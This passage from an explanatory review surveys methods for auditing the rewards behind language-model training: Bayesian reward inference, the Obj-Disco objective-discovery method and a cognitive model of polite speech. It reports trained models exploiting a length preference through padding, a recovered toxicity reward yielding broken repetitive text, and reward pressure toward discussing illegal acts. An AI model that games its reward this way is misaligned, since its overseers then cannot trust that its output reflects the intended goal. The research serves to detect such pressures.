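Beigi and colleagues also broke the recovered reward into components to find which ones were responsible for undesirable habits. For models that exploited a preference for length, they found 22 such components. Eight involved verbose elaboration, six repetition, five unnecessary caveats and three list-like padding. This breakdown is more informative than a single score for length. However, the method needs about 100 to 500 answers already labelled as examples of the problem, so an investigator must suspect a feature before using the method to explain it.

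In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) address the ambiguity by estimating a range of plausible rewards. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the trained model and one from its baseline, and assume that the reward usually favours the trained model's answer. They model the reward as a weighted sum of numerical properties of the text and use Bayes's rule to infer a probability distribution over the weights.

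For most of their tests, they trained small models with a known toxicity classifier as the reward. They estimated the distribution in five rounds, adding new pairs in each. When they used the average reward from the first round to train a new model, it avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, broken text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the original classifier. The first estimate fitted some of the evidence but poorly matched what the classifier rewarded. An investigator who had not trained a model on that estimate could have missed the mismatch.

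On a second task, where the model was trained with a known reward for helpfulness, the recovered reward scored the trained model's answer higher than the baseline's in about 73% of pairs. Even the true reward wouldn't reach 100%, since the baseline sometimes gives the better answer.

Bou and colleagues argue that they have reduced the ambiguity because the distribution narrows over successive rounds. But such a distribution usually narrows as data accumulate, even if the chosen properties omit something the true reward depends on, as the regression in the earlier example omitted thoroughness.

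### Describing a reward in words

Even a correctly recovered reward is only a function that gives scores. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, try to describe a reward in ordinary language. Their method, Obj-Disco, builds up a list of objectives such as "increase response length" by repeating the following steps:

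1. Find prompts on which the objectives found so far explain the reward least well.
2. Show a language model how the answers to these prompts changed across checkpoints, and ask it to propose objectives that describe the change.
3. Choose the proposal that explains most of the remaining reward.
4. Keep it only if it passes two checks. Language-model judges who see only its description must score answers in nearly the same way, and its average score across checkpoints must follow a predictable trend.

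The trend can be a straight line or a curve that levels off. This removes accidental differences but could also exclude a feature that rose early in training and later fell.

Obj-Disco needs checkpoints from throughout training as well as finished outputs. It also needs the reward itself, because its first and third steps measure how much of the reward remains unexplained. An outsider could use it on an open model trained with a public reward model, but not on a commercial chatbot.

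Chen and colleagues tested Obj-Disco first on rewards they built from three objectives they had chosen, then on public reward models. They report that it captured over 90% of the reward behaviour in both settings. To calculate this figure, they trained a new model on the discovered objectives, scored its answers with the original reward, and divided its average score by the average score of a model trained on the original reward.

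The figure can overstate the recovery because it includes reward the model already earned before training. Suppose answers average 6 points before training, 10 after training on the original reward, and 9.2 after training on the discovered objectives. The new model reaches 92% of the final score but only 80% of the improvement. A high figure also doesn't prove that the objectives are the right ones, since training on a correlated objective could raise the same reward.

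In a human study, participants saw an answer from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four others. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, answers from models trained on objectives from two simpler methods 27.1% and 16.7% of the time, and the answer from the model before training 20.6% of the time. In a separate study, participants tried to identify the objective behind a set of example answers, where guessing would give 25%. They succeeded 39.9% of the time when Obj-Disco selected the examples and 25.5% of the time when the examples were selected at random.

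Obj-Disco can also uncover pressures that a developer didn't intend. Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot with a public reward model for helpfulness, then ran Obj-Disco 34 times. It found an undesirable objective, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts, in 58.8% of runs. Asking a language model to list all the objectives at once never found one. Checking 15 objectives that the researchers had written in advance found one in 44.1% of runs. The difference between that rate and Obj-Disco's could be due to chance.

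The intermediate checkpoints seem to help. Obj-Disco found the undesirable behaviour in three of four trials when it had the whole sequence of checkpoints, and in one of four when it had only the first and last. Four trials are too few to be sure, but the whole sequence also usually gave better results on rewards with known objectives.

### Fitting a model of polite speech

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, also followed language models across checkpoints, but chose the possible values in advance. They used a psychological model of how people decide what to say when the truth might hurt. For example, a speaker who thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five might call it "not amazing".

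In this model, the probability of choosing a remark is proportional to exp(αU), where

U = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation.

Informativeness is how well the remark lets a listener infer the speaker's real opinion. Kindness is how favourable an opinion the listener is likely to infer. Self-presentation is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The number α controls how consistently the speaker chooses the remark with the highest U.

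The researchers gave language models short scenes like the one about the cake, each with eight possible remarks, and estimated the weights from the models' choices. They tested every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets, and two training methods (DPO and PPO). In every combination, the largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training.

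Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led to a higher weight on informativeness, while training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset led to a higher weight on kindness. The starting model had a more lasting effect than the feedback. Qwen kept a higher weight on informativeness than Llama under both datasets and both training methods (DPO and PPO), and the two models did not converge. The choice of method usually made little difference.

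Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback dataset or the method. If so, two models could differ in candour even if their developers used identical feedback, which would make it harder to infer the feedback from the outputs.

The design may have understated the effect of feedback and method, because each model trained on the preference data only once and the PPO reward model trained on parts of both datasets.

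Unlike Obj-Disco, this approach needs no reward, so the researchers could apply it to commercial chatbots. But the weights reflect a model's instructions as well as its training. Prompting a model to make someone feel good, for instance, sharply reduced the weight on informativeness. The approach also can't discover a value that isn't already in the equation, and choosing among eight fixed remarks is very different from ordinary conversation.

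A larger problem is that both starting models were "Instruct" versions, which their developers had already trained as assistants, and not base models in the sense used here. The lasting difference between Qwen and Llama could therefore come from the web text, the example answers or earlier preference training. Separating these causes would require repeating the experiment from base models.
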